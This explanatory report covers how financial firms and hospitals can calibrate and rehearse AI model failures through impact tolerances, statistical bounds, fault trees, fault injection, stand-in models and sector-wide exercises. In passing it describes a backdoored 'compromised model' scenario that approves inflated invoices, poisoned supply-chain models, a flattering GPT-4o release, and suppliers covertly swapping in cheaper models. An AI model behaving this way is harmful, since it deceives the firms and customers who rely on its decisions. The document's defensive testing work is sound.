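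The FCA requires UK financial firms to test whether they can stay within their impact tolerances during a "severe but plausible" disruption, but neither the FCA nor the PRA defines the phrase. According to the Investment Association's *Operational Resilience* (2024), a guide from the trade body for UK investment managers, the regulators deliberately left it undefined so that its meaning could change with the risks. As a result, the association's members interpreted it in different ways.

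The PRA, as quoted in the guide, does not require firms to stay within tolerance in circumstances "beyond severe or implausible". It still wants them to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed it, because their boards need to know the firms' limits.

A plausible scenario can have a low probability. The guide explains that regulators want firms to stop asking how likely an event is and ask whether it could happen, since many improbable events have happened. This makes sense because a good exercise also prepares a firm for events that nobody chose to test. For example, a bank that practises for a government order cutting off its model will also be better prepared if the model's provider goes bankrupt.

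### How firms set duration and scale

Fourteen investment firms, with help from the consultancy PwC, compared their existing scenarios and looked at real incidents. They then agreed on a short and a long duration for each type of loss. A scenario shorter than the short duration may be too mild, and one longer than the long duration may start to seem implausible.

| Loss | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
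| A systemic technology provider is unavailable | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Much of a service's critical data is corrupted | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| One technology behind a service fails completely | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| A supplier suffers a cyberattack | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
| A fifth of the staff behind a service are absent | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| An office or data centre is unusable | 24 hours | 6 months |

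Some AI failures have lasted longer than the durations in this table. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, while the table's maximum for a systemic provider is 24 hours. The entry closest to silent degradation is corrupted data, at no more than 48 hours, but the Claude faults described earlier lasted between 4 and 34 days. The guide came out in March 2024, before these failures, and firms may go outside its ranges. A firm that treated the long durations as upper limits would reject scenarios that have since happened.

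Firms also have a reason to choose scenarios they can pass, because the rules require them to stay within tolerance. The FCA has told firms that some of their scenarios are not severe enough. The guide suggests starting with a baseline the firm considers severe but plausible, then adding "stress factors" during the test until the service can no longer stay within tolerance.

### How little an empty record proves

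Suppose a bank has used a model for three years without a serious failure. If failures arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is approximately

3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After three years without a failure, the bank still can't rule out a rate of one failure a year. To lower that bound to one failure in 20 years, it would need 60 years without a failure.

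Even that bound assumes that the technology stayed the same. If the bank moved to a new model six months ago, perhaps only those six months count, and the bound rises to six failures a year. The rule also assumes that the bank would have noticed every failure. If its checks detect only 15% of silent faults, as in the earlier example of a firm that checks 120 outputs, three years with no detected failures give a bound of 3 / (3 × 0.15), or almost seven a year.

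If 20 banks all rent the same model, combining their three-year records gives 60 bank-years but still only three years of observing the provider. The upper bound on the rate of faults that affect the whole service is therefore still about one a year.

### Analogues and near misses

Scenario designers can draw on failures in other fields that share a mechanism with the scenario, not just a superficial resemblance. They find a past event for each of the scenario's parameters and note what does not carry over. Cloud outages help estimate how long it takes to repair a data centre, and sterling's fall in 2016 shows how automatic selling can trigger more selling. CrowdStrike's faulty file is useful for estimating how fast an update spreads, but it is a poor guide to how soon anyone notices a fault.

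Loss figures borrowed from similar events are rough even when those events were visible. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. Analogues also come mostly from failures that left a public record, so a designer who relies on them alone will end up with mostly outage scenarios.

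Near misses, where something went wrong but luck or a late check prevented the harm, are more common than losses. A bank can count them and estimate what share would normally cause harm. Suppose it logs 20 a year for three years and none causes harm. By the rule of three, the share that causes harm could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, which is one a year. Three years without a loss already gave that bound, so the count alone does not improve the estimate.

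The count becomes useful when the bank knows how well its checks work. If staff plant errors and the checks catch 98% of them, the estimate falls to 0.4 failures a year. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, and staff who fear blame will report fewer near misses.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and breaks it down into the conditions that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the conditions if all of them must hold, and adds the probabilities if any one condition is enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

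Suppose a provider has four quality faults a year, half of them last at least two weeks, a fifth of those affect the kind of work a bank does, and the bank's own checks miss 85%. The expected number of long, unnoticed faults is

4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.34 a year

or about one every three years. The tree shows which estimate matters most and where better data would help. But it leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, and simple multiplication fails when two safeguards share a weakness. If engineers had given CrowdStrike's tests and its validator a 1% chance each of missing a bad file, they would have calculated one miss in 10,000. Because both missed the same miscount, the real figure could have been close to one in 100.

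### Weighting experts by their record

Many of these inputs come from experts. Nedim Baruh, who runs operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase, recalls that scenario analysis once meant gathering specialists in a room and asking how large a loss could be. Validation teams then began to ask for evidence. In Naim and Baruh's *Industrialising the challenge process*, an interview paid for by a contributor, Patrick Naim of the risk-modelling firm Elseware describes splitting each estimate into exposure (what could be affected), occurrence (how likely the event is) and impact (what it costs). He also warns against false precision and recommends aiming for the right order of magnitude. Naim has an interest in the subject because his company is developing an AI tool to look for evidence against experts' assumptions, but his warning applies whether or not the tool is used.

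Organisers using a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke test the experts before asking them about the scenario. Each expert answers about ten questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't, such as how long a provider's worst outage lasted in a given year. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The organisers score how often the truth falls in each part of the range and how narrow the ranges are, then multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. The experts then answer the real question in the same form, and the organisers use the weights to combine their answers.

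An expert's weight depends mostly on accuracy. Over ten questions, a good expert's ranges should miss the true answer about once, which gives an accuracy score of around 0.7. A confident expert whose ranges miss six times, three too high and three too low, scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative, the first gets over 99% of their combined weight.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. For AI failures, most questions with known answers are about outages, and someone who is good at estimating repair times may be bad at estimating how long a subtle fault would go unnoticed. Organisers could ask providers for unpublished incident data and use it to write better questions.

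### Working back from an intolerable outcome

A reverse stress test starts with the damage, as in the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a day with a model and decides that it could not tolerate 5,000 extra wrong ones. It then works out which combinations would reach that number:

- 2 extra errors per hundred decisions for 25 days
- 5 per hundred for 10 days
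- 10 per hundred for 5 days

Next, the bank looks for a cause of each. Past faults have lasted longer than 25 days, so the first is plausible. The last is hard to believe if staff read the model's answers, but more plausible if its decisions go straight to customers. The bank has found a scenario worth testing without estimating any probability.

The result depends on which outcome the exercise starts from. A bank that sets its limit at 500,000 wrong decisions may conclude that nothing could cause that many. Participants also tend to stop at the first cause they recognise, so organisers should ask for several.

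### Lookalike distributions

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes borrowing a whole distribution, the range of outcomes and how often each occurs, from a field with better records. One version adds a small chance of an extreme failure to the distribution for ordinary automation. The other starts by assuming that the AI performs like the process it replaces, then updates the distribution as results come in and tests whether its shape still fits.

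Perrier's example is an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. He uses two simulations to model the business without AI, with AI only in the warehouse, and with AI throughout. One links the stages with a copula, a formula that makes bad results tend to occur together. The other uses a Markov chain, in which each stage can move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

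| Simulated cost or time | No AI | AI in the warehouse | AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: mean | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: mean of the worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain: mean | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: mean of the worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average but makes the worst cases worse. Only the copula simulation supports the claim about the average. In both simulations, the worst cases get worse when AI runs every stage, but Perrier assumed rare, severe AI failures, so this is not a finding about AI. One of those assumptions also looks wrong, because the supposedly extreme forecasting errors average 3.7%, while ordinary errors from the same AI average about 8%.

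The probability assumed for a rare failure can decide the conclusion. Perrier's warehouse robot takes 8 units of time on average, compared with 10 for the old process. If a rare failure took 100 units, the robot would still be faster on average as long as failures made up less than 2.2% of runs. Someone who has never seen the robot fail cannot tell whether the failure rate is 1%, which would leave it faster than the old process, or 3%, which would make it slower.

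Borrowing is invalid if the two fields fail in different ways. Warehouse machines usually stop when they break, so their records are a poor guide to how long a fluent but wrong model keeps running. They also tend to break one at a time, and a distribution fitted to single breakdowns can't show how likely a thousand customers are to fail together. Updating may not work either, because a provider may replace the model before enough results have accumulated. Perrier acknowledges that AI data are scarce and that failure patterns may change quickly. His method is most useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions.

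### Insurers' AI scenarios

Insurers need loss estimates to set prices, but their recent work on AI failures contains more categories than figures. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the catastrophe-modelling company CyberCube, sorts AI events into six families. One covers failures in the AI supply chain, including poisoned, withdrawn and unavailable models. The paper also mentions a flawed model version used by many companies, and models that degrade unnoticed as the world changes. It doesn't estimate losses for any of these. It explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what the company uses it for.

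The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses in the Lloyd's insurance market, surveyed its members in 2025 because it had no claims data. It received 144 responses about 65 scenarios and had enough answers to analyse four of them, two of which are relevant here.

| Scenario | How likely (1–5) | Size of loss (1–5) | Said a loss could reach the full policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
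| AI gives a client wrong advice | 2.8 | 3.8 | 58% |
| An AI malfunction takes systems down | 3.4 | 2.9 | 25% |

Respondents thus considered downtime more likely, but wrong advice more expensive. This is a reason to test other scenarios as well as outages, but a weak one, because the percentages for downtime are consistent with only eight answers. The survey measured losses as a share of policy limits, not in pounds.

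Older cyber scenarios do have loss estimates. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) gives a figure of $14.3 billion for a long outage at a leading cloud provider. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). That figure is a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion, so the worst version can have a weight of at most about 7%.

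These figures would be misleading for a degraded model. Actuarial Review describes an argument that cyber losses have a lower ceiling than losses from other catastrophes because people can reverse much of the damage, but adds that this assumption may hold less well for language models. For instance, restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo the decisions already made.

### Calibrating two weeks of silent degradation

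Suppose a group of banks makes 2 million decisions a day with one shared model, the model gets worse, and nobody notices for about two weeks. The earlier sections give precedents for most of these assumptions.

| Setting | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the fault is fixed | 4 (Claude Code's instruction to shorten answers) | 14 (close to the 15 days of lost reasoning) | 34 (Claude Code's lower reasoning effort) |
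| Share of requests affected | 0.8% (misrouting in early August 2025) | 16% (the same fault in its worst hour) | 100% (the flattering GPT-4o, once fully released) |
| Extra errors per 100 affected requests | 2 (the fall in GPT-6 Luna's health score) | 3 (the drop on one Claude evaluation) | 9 (no precedent) |
| Which cases go wrong | Random ones (the compiler fault) | The same users repeatedly (misrouting) | One type of case (sessions left idle for an hour) |

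The number of extra wrong decisions is

decisions per day × days × share affected × extra error rate

The central values give 2,000,000 × 14 × 0.16 × 0.03, or about 134,000. Using all the low values gives 1,280, and using all the high values gives 6.1 million. Neither extreme makes a good exercise, because the low one would hardly trouble a bank and the high one would require a large fault affecting every request to go unnoticed for almost five weeks.

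Changing one setting at a time is more informative. Raising the duration to its high value gives about 326,000 wrong decisions, raising the error rate gives 403,000, and raising the share of requests gives 840,000, so the share deserves the most attention. A fault that affects everyone should come to light sooner, as the GPT-4o fault did, but even four days at a 100% share would produce 240,000 wrong decisions at the central error rate.

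The precedents are weaker evidence than the table makes them look. Most come from one provider that published unusually detailed accounts, and several concern a programming tool. A drop in a test score is not the same as an increase in wrong loan decisions. The 16% level lasted an hour, so a scenario that holds it for two weeks is harsher than what happened. The 9-point rise comes from the earlier sampling example, in which a firm with 120 checks would probably detect an increase from 2% to 11%. If a fault affects only some requests, errors could be much more frequent among those requests and still go unnoticed.

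The central version is still a reasonable baseline, because the mechanism is known and similar faults have lasted as long. It also becomes severe once the banks start reviewing past decisions. If the provider can identify the affected requests, the banks must check 4.48 million decisions. At five minutes each, a thousand reviewers working seven hours a day would need 53 days. If it can't, the banks must consider all 28 million. Organisers can use uncertainty about which requests were affected as the first stress factor and a larger share of affected requests as the second.

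### The dispute over probabilities

Some risk managers would leave out probabilities because a board may dismiss a scenario given a 2% chance a year, and that figure may be little more than a guess. Insurers can't avoid such figures. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, will be 10 percentage points worse than planned. But insurers have years of cyber claims to draw on and no similar history for degraded models.

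Disagreement remains even when people avoid numbers. The Investment Association advises against treating "plausible" as a level of probability, but the Lloyd's Market Association's scale does so by placing it halfway between "highly unlikely" and "highly likely". Two managers can agree that a scenario is plausible when one means once in five years and the other means once in 500 years.

Plausibility is enough for choosing which scenarios to rehearse, but deciding what to spend on them requires at least a rough probability. Suppose a bank can reserve backup capacity for £730,000 a year, and that capacity would save it £5 million in a failure. The reservation pays for itself if the chance of a failure in a given year is above 14.6%. Experts who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

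Their estimates can go wrong if the scenario is too well written. In experiments in the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it. In the same way, "a new model version misreads part-time income and a bank wrongly refuses thousands of loans" may sound more likely than "a bank wrongly refuses thousands of loans". If a story has five independent details, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 8%.

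The Investment Association recommends including a root cause because it makes a test more believable and affects how a firm should respond. This is good advice for running an exercise, but the added detail distorts judgements of how likely the scenario is. Designers should first ask experts how likely the broad event is, then add details such as part-time workers.

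## Putting AI failures into exercises

Organisers can start an outage exercise with a single inject. But if they tell participants that a model's error rate has doubled, they remove the work of detecting the failure, which took Anthropic's engineers weeks in 2025. Such a scenario needs to include faulty answers that participants could find or miss.

### Three levels of realism

The PRA mentions paper-based assessments, simulations and live-systems testing in its guidance on scenario tests, and the FCA lists the same methods. For an AI failure, organisers can tell participants that a model has failed, give them prepared faulty outputs, or alter a running system.

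If organisers tell participants about the fault, the exercise is effectively a tabletop, which tests decisions and lines of authority. An Australian government guide, *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), describes guided discussions of problems such as incorrect AI outputs and supplier risk. Participants need no technical knowledge. Such a discussion can't show whether anyone would have noticed the fault, because the organisers announced it.

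Organisers might prepare AI outputs in advance, for example by putting known mistakes into ten of 200 patient summaries, and ask staff to review them all as usual. They can then count how many mistakes staff catch and how many they report. But the summaries never pass through the hospital's monitoring, logs or automatic switch to a backup, so the exercise doesn't test those.

Altering a running system tests the software and the staff together, and can expose dependencies that nobody wrote down, like the German hotel's chlorine alerts. But it costs the most, it can do real harm, and its results apply only to the fault the organisers chose. It also shows little about how the provider would respond unless the provider takes part.

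### Fault injection in software engineering

Fault injection means deliberately causing a limited fault to see how a system responds. Engineers who do this on large running systems call it chaos engineering. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short description of the method that was last updated in 2019, lists four steps: define normal behaviour, predict that it will continue, introduce a realistic fault, and look for a difference between the affected group and a control group. A review of the field, *Chaos Engineering* (2024), adds thresholds that stop the experiment automatically and a way to restore the system afterwards.

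A hospital could test the backup for its patient summaries like this:

1. Define normal behaviour: 98% of summaries arrive within 20 seconds.
2. Predict the effect: if the main model stops responding, the backup takes over and the figure stays above 95%.
3. Introduce a limited fault: block the main model for one ward for ten minutes.
4. Measure: compare that ward with a similar one.
5. Stop: restore the main model after ten minutes, or at once if the figure falls below 90%.

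The measure should reflect what users experience. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), an early account from Netflix, uses the number of video streams that customers start each second, which a computer can count automatically. A degraded model is harder to measure, because the summaries would still arrive within 20 seconds and somebody would have to read them to find out whether they had got worse.

### Where a fault can enter

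- The gateway is the software that forwards an organisation's requests to its models. Organisers can delay, refuse, shorten or replace answers there without changing the model or the application.
- Retrieved data are the documents and records that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. Organisers can substitute last year's price list.
- Tool results are what an agent gets back from other programs. The injector in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a random number before each tool call, then returns the real result, an altered one or an error message.
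- The model itself can give way to a weaker one, or organisers can change its instructions or settings.

When several agents work together, organisers can also interfere with the messages between them. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can do this and can also inject faults into model and tool calls.

The correct diagnosis in an exercise depends on where the organisers introduce the fault. A bank could cause the same mistaken refusal by entering an applicant's monthly salary as annual income or by changing the model's answer at the gateway, then test whether staff can tell which fault caused it.

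Designers should also check whether a fault rate applies to each case or each step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies it to each step, so longer tasks are more likely to have a fault. At 2% a step, 18% of ten-step cases will have at least one fault. To affect only 2% of those cases, the designer would have to set the rate at about 0.2% a step.

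### What fault injection has shown about agents

Agents cope much better with a failure that comes with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 simulated tasks in areas such as travel booking and share trading, for 1,920 runs in total. In most runs, one tool call timed out, used a tool that had disappeared, used a setting whose name had changed, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a wrong value 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs where the tool worked properly. Asking the agent to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models.

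*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar gap across five agent configurations and 120 scenarios. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool failed or changed its format, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented a figure from the 2011 census as current. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but none of the remedies helped much with stale data.

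A larger model is not necessarily more robust. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected a mix of faults based on discussions in 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion weights kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. The fall is probably steeper than in ordinary use because about 91% of the injected faults were permanent. Permanent faults were common in the discussions because people are more likely to report a bug that doesn't go away.

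How agents share their work may matter more than which model they use. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, agents that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3% of tasks. Agents in a flat layout completed 53%, mainly because the last agent could often get the missing evidence another way. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures came without immediate warning.

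AgentChaos, a free tool that alters the model's answers before an agent receives them, gives more mixed evidence. Cutting answers to 30% of their length did the most harm, and diagnostic methods recognised this fault only 4.3% of the time. In the project page's own figures for one coding benchmark, only the most fragile system, MapCoder, keeps the same robustness rank across four models. The other three systems change places, although the page claims that the ranking stays the same whichever model is used.

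These experiments also show why an exercise needs a control group. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. Without the fault-free comparison, the timeout would seem to have changed the outcome of about 40% of runs. Of the faults tested, only a missing tool clearly made the result worse.

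*SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but mean different things, because in one the agent later had access to information that contradicted the error. Likewise, if nothing in a claimant's file contradicts a planted figure, a human checker who misses it has done nothing wrong. None of these studies tested human staff, so they can't show how well people in a hospital or claims office would notice a fault.

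### Building a stand-in model

A stand-in model is a deliberately weakened or scripted substitute that simulates the failing model in an exercise. Organisers can build one in three ways.

They can use a smaller or older model, which makes its own fluent, believable mistakes. If the normal model has an error rate of p, the weaker one has an error rate of q, and the gateway sends a share ε of requests to the weaker one, the overall error rate is

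(1 − ε)p + εq

With p at 2% and q at 6%, sending half the requests to the weaker model gives 4%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes dishonest suppliers mixing in a cheaper model in the same way. Organisers need to measure q on their own work first, because a weaker model may hardly differ from the original. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three statistical tests could reliably distinguish two small models from copies compressed to 8 bits per weight.

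Organisers can also have staff verify a set of recorded answers, plant errors in some of them, and replay the set to participants. Everyone receives the same material, and organisers know exactly which answers are wrong. But a participant may ask something that has no recorded answer. Mazumder and Lia's software handles this by replaying recorded tool results until the agent makes a different request, then switching to the live tools.

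Checkers' scores in an exercise depend partly on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst 30, and the seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. An exercise that uses only altered figures could therefore make checkers look better than they are. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and exercise organisers face the same uncertainty about the errors they plant.

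In controlled alteration, the normal model answers questions and the exercise organizers then change some of its answers, for instance by swapping two dates or deleting a condition. This works for any question, and the organizers keep a record of each change. But the unaltered answers still contain the model's own errors, and a crude edit may be easier to spot than a real mistake.

| Stand-in | Realism | Repeatability | Do organisers know which answers are wrong? |
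|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older model | High, though its mistakes may differ from those of a degraded main model | Low, because answers vary between runs | Only after staff have checked them |
| Recorded answers with planted errors | Depends on how well the errors copy real ones | High | Yes |
| Controlled alteration of live output | Good for new questions; crude edits may stand out | Medium: the alterations can repeat, but the model's answers vary | They know the planted errors, but not the model's own |

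Recorded answers are usually best for a one-day exercise, and controlled alteration is usually best for one that lasts weeks. In either case, organisers should keep signs of the exercise out of the logs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes every label that identifies an injected fault before anyone tries to diagnose it, and stores the labels separately for scoring.

### Injects for each scenario

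In every row below, a small control team knows the whole plan and can stop the exercise.

| Scenario | What to inject | Who else is told | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | A stand-in with a slightly higher error rate | Senior managers; staff know only that tests happen | Days until someone investigates; wrong decisions by then | Someone raises the alarm, or the planned period ends |
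| Faulty update | A routine release notice and a stand-in that agrees too readily | Managers; testers get only the notice | Whether the acceptance test blocks it; hours to roll back | Staff have restored the old version |
| Compromised model | Approvals of inflated invoices from an invented supplier | The head of security | Whether anyone connects the cases and saves the logs | Staff find the trigger, or are about to change real passwords |
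| Withdrawn access | A legal notice, then a block on the model in a test system | Everyone, but not how long it lasts | Hours until the fallback works; share of work it handles | The fallback has run for a full shift |
| Insolvency | Press reports, slower support, then an insolvency filing | All participants | The date on which each firm decides to move | The service closes or a buyer appears |
| Rationed capacity | Refusals and delays at the gateway | IT managers, but not the priority rule | Slowest 5% of responses; retries; which work goes first | Retries begin to slow other systems |
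| Many agents misbehaving together | The same signal to many test agents with pretend money | Firms and the supervisor, but not the signal | Combined total of actions; minutes to stop them | The total reaches a preset limit |
| AI failure during another crisis | One inject from above, plus the loss of its fallback | Crisis managers | Share of urgent work completed | A real emergency needs the staff |

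### A claims office with a doubled error rate

Suppose an insurer's claims office uses a model to handle 2,000 cases a day, and staff check 100 of the results. The model normally gets 2% wrong. The exercise's organisers replace it with a stand-in that gets 4% wrong, working on a parallel copy of the cases. This would mean 40 extra wrong decisions a day if the stand-in's decisions took effect. Checkers who catch every error in their sample should now expect to find about four a day instead of two.

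They can't tell the stand-in from the normal model in a day, because the daily error counts overlap. They would find four or more errors on about one day in seven with the normal model, and two or fewer on nearly a quarter of days with the stand-in. A reliable comparison needs about 1,140 checks (see the section on silent degradation), which would take a little over eleven days. The cumulative sum chart from that section would raise the alarm after three and a half days on average. A one-day exercise must therefore compress time or raise the error rate.

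To compress time, organisers could have staff check 1,140 prepared cases in one day. At five minutes each, that takes 14 people about seven hours, whereas the usual 100 checks take little more than one person's day. This tests whether staff can recognise a 4% error rate given enough cases, but not whether the usual checkers would stay alert for eleven days. Organisers can save the labour by giving managers a new day's tally every half hour, which fits eleven days into five and a half hours. The exercise then tests when managers decide to act and whom they call, but nobody has to find an error.

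If organisers raise the error rate instead, it has to reach about 12% for 100 checks to give the same 80% chance of detection. Staff examine realistic cases at their normal pace, and managers can respond the same afternoon. But twelve errors are much easier to notice than four, so an office that passes the exercise could still miss the original fault.

People may also be more likely to catch each error when errors are frequent. In a 2005 laboratory study of simulated baggage searches, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of images did. Checking insurance claims is a different task, but the same effect could make an exercise with a 12% error rate overstate even more how well people catch errors.

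If the office can spare the staff time, the best choice is to run the stand-in at 4% for three weeks. Over fifteen working days, staff would make 1,500 checks, which would take 125 hours on top of their real work and give about a 90% chance of detection. Managers can then spend a day on a tabletop exercise that starts from their own staff's figures. If the same checkers also spend some weeks on the copy with the normal model, organisers can see how often the checkers raise false alarms.

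### Protecting real customers

O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* reminds engineers who plan experiments on running systems that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* prefers tests on real traffic, since systems behave differently under artificial conditions, but makes the engineer responsible for limiting the harm. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviewed the literature and found surprisingly few sources that cover such tests.

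A short live test can be reasonable when the fault is visible and easy to reverse, such as blocking a model for ten minutes at a quiet time. Planting wrong answers in live decisions is harder to justify, because a patient or claimant may act on one before anyone can correct it.

A parallel copy works like the shadow run of a new model version, so customers never receive the stand-in's decisions. The copy must have no connection to payments, outgoing letters or patients' records, and organisers should remove names where they can. They should also test it under a realistic load, since the worst fault in Pandey and Singh's switching software appeared only when the software handled many conversations at once.

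An abort rule needs a numerical threshold and a named person who can stop the exercise without calling a meeting. For the claims office, the rule could be to stop if a single planted error leaves the copy, or if the backlog of real cases passes 200. The control team should test the off switch before the exercise begins. It also needs a code word for a real problem, because staff may otherwise dismiss a real fault as part of the exercise.

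Once these protections exist, organisers can repeat the test with little extra work. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault injection for agents at least once a month, with written criteria for how well the fallback should work and how fast the system should recover. AWS sells a fault injection service, so it has an interest in frequent testing. Still, a hospital that changes its prompts and models several times a year can't rely on one annual exercise.

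### Announced and unannounced tests

People tend to check more carefully when they know an exercise is under way. Suppose the office's checkers normally catch 60% of errors but catch 90% on the day of an announced test. They would need about 13 days to detect the doubling reliably at the higher rate, but about 19 at their normal rate. A plan based on the exercise would underestimate the detection time by almost a week.

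In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries for a planted wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. The experiment did not test people, but extra effort may help them catch more errors too, so organisers should at least give checkers their usual time per case and record how long they take.

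An unannounced test avoids some of this extra attention, but staff who believe the failure is real may shut down a working system, call the police or send a regulator the first report that DORA requires within hours. The control team therefore has to intercept messages before they leave the organisation. Staff may also resent being tricked, especially if a missed error could count against them.

A compromise is to announce that tests will happen during the next three months without giving dates. Airports do something similar when their X-ray software inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then displays a message that the image was a test. A claims office could show its checkers a few altered answers every week and restore the originals before any decision goes out. Once checkers are used to the tests, the results should be closer to their normal performance. Organisers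 can also ask checkers afterwards when they first suspected a test, and score the errors they caught before that point separately.

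## What sector-wide exercises have tested so far

An exercise at one insurer can't show what happens when fifty firms turn to the same backup in the same hour. Financial authorities have run sector-wide exercises for years, mostly about cyberattacks and outages. Several of the newest include AI, usually as a tool that attackers use. That is a different problem from an AI service failing, because AI-assisted attacks could hit even a bank that uses no AI, and excellent security wouldn't necessarily prevent a bank's own model from giving wrong answers.

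### The Bank of England's cyber stress tests

In 2022 the Bank of England asked firms that provide or use a UK retail payments scheme to model a disruption that corrupted its data. One of the main findings in the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* was that firms should plan to limit the harm as well as to make payments another way. If a customer's wages don't arrive, for example, the bank can provide credit until they do. A bank with a faulty model could similarly extend existing overdrafts while staff recheck the model's refusals.

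This test is the closest published precedent for silent degradation, because wrong data can do harm while a system keeps running. But the firms knew from the start that the data were corrupt, so they worked on their response and did not have to detect the fault. Payment data are also easier to check than a model's output, since two banks can compare their records of a transfer.

The results led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to revise its impact tolerance for payments. The committee had originally expected firms to complete payments by the end of the day they were due. It now accepts that when data are corrupt, rushing to meet that deadline may do more harm than missing it. A hospital faces the same choice when it decides how soon to switch a suspect model back on.

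The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which handle large transactions between financial institutions. Providers and users modelled several hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank looked at how trouble could spread through financial losses, stalled operations and lost confidence.

One finding was about disconnection, where a firm protects itself by cutting its links to a disrupted firm. The Bank wants firms to understand disconnection well enough to keep their links to payment systems and clearing houses where the risk allows. Banks would face a similar decision about whether to disconnect a bank whose payment agents ran on a compromised model, since cutting it off entirely would also block its customers' legitimate payments.

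The FCA also confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when firms prioritize transactions that matter for financial stability. Banks would need similar guidance during a brownout at an AI provider, when they might have to choose which customers' requests to send first.

### SIMEX and the cloud scenario of 2026

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which the UK authorities work with financial firms and the trade body UK Finance, runs a market-wide simulation called SIMEX. Its scenarios have changed over the years:

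- November 2018: firms responded in real time to a long, broad cyberattack. They then worked more slowly through a protracted outage at a globally important bank, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*.
- 2022: 50 regulated firms dealt with a major operational disruption, as described in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22 a two day market wide simulation exercise*.
- 2024: an infrastructure failure forced the whole sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024).
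- October 2026: firms simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports.

The 2018 exercise involved 29 financial firms and showed room for improvement in coordination, recovery and communications. Firms also differed in how readily they would suspend a service, which could have "significant knock-on effects" (Central Banking's *BoE finds room for improvement in cyber attack exercise*).

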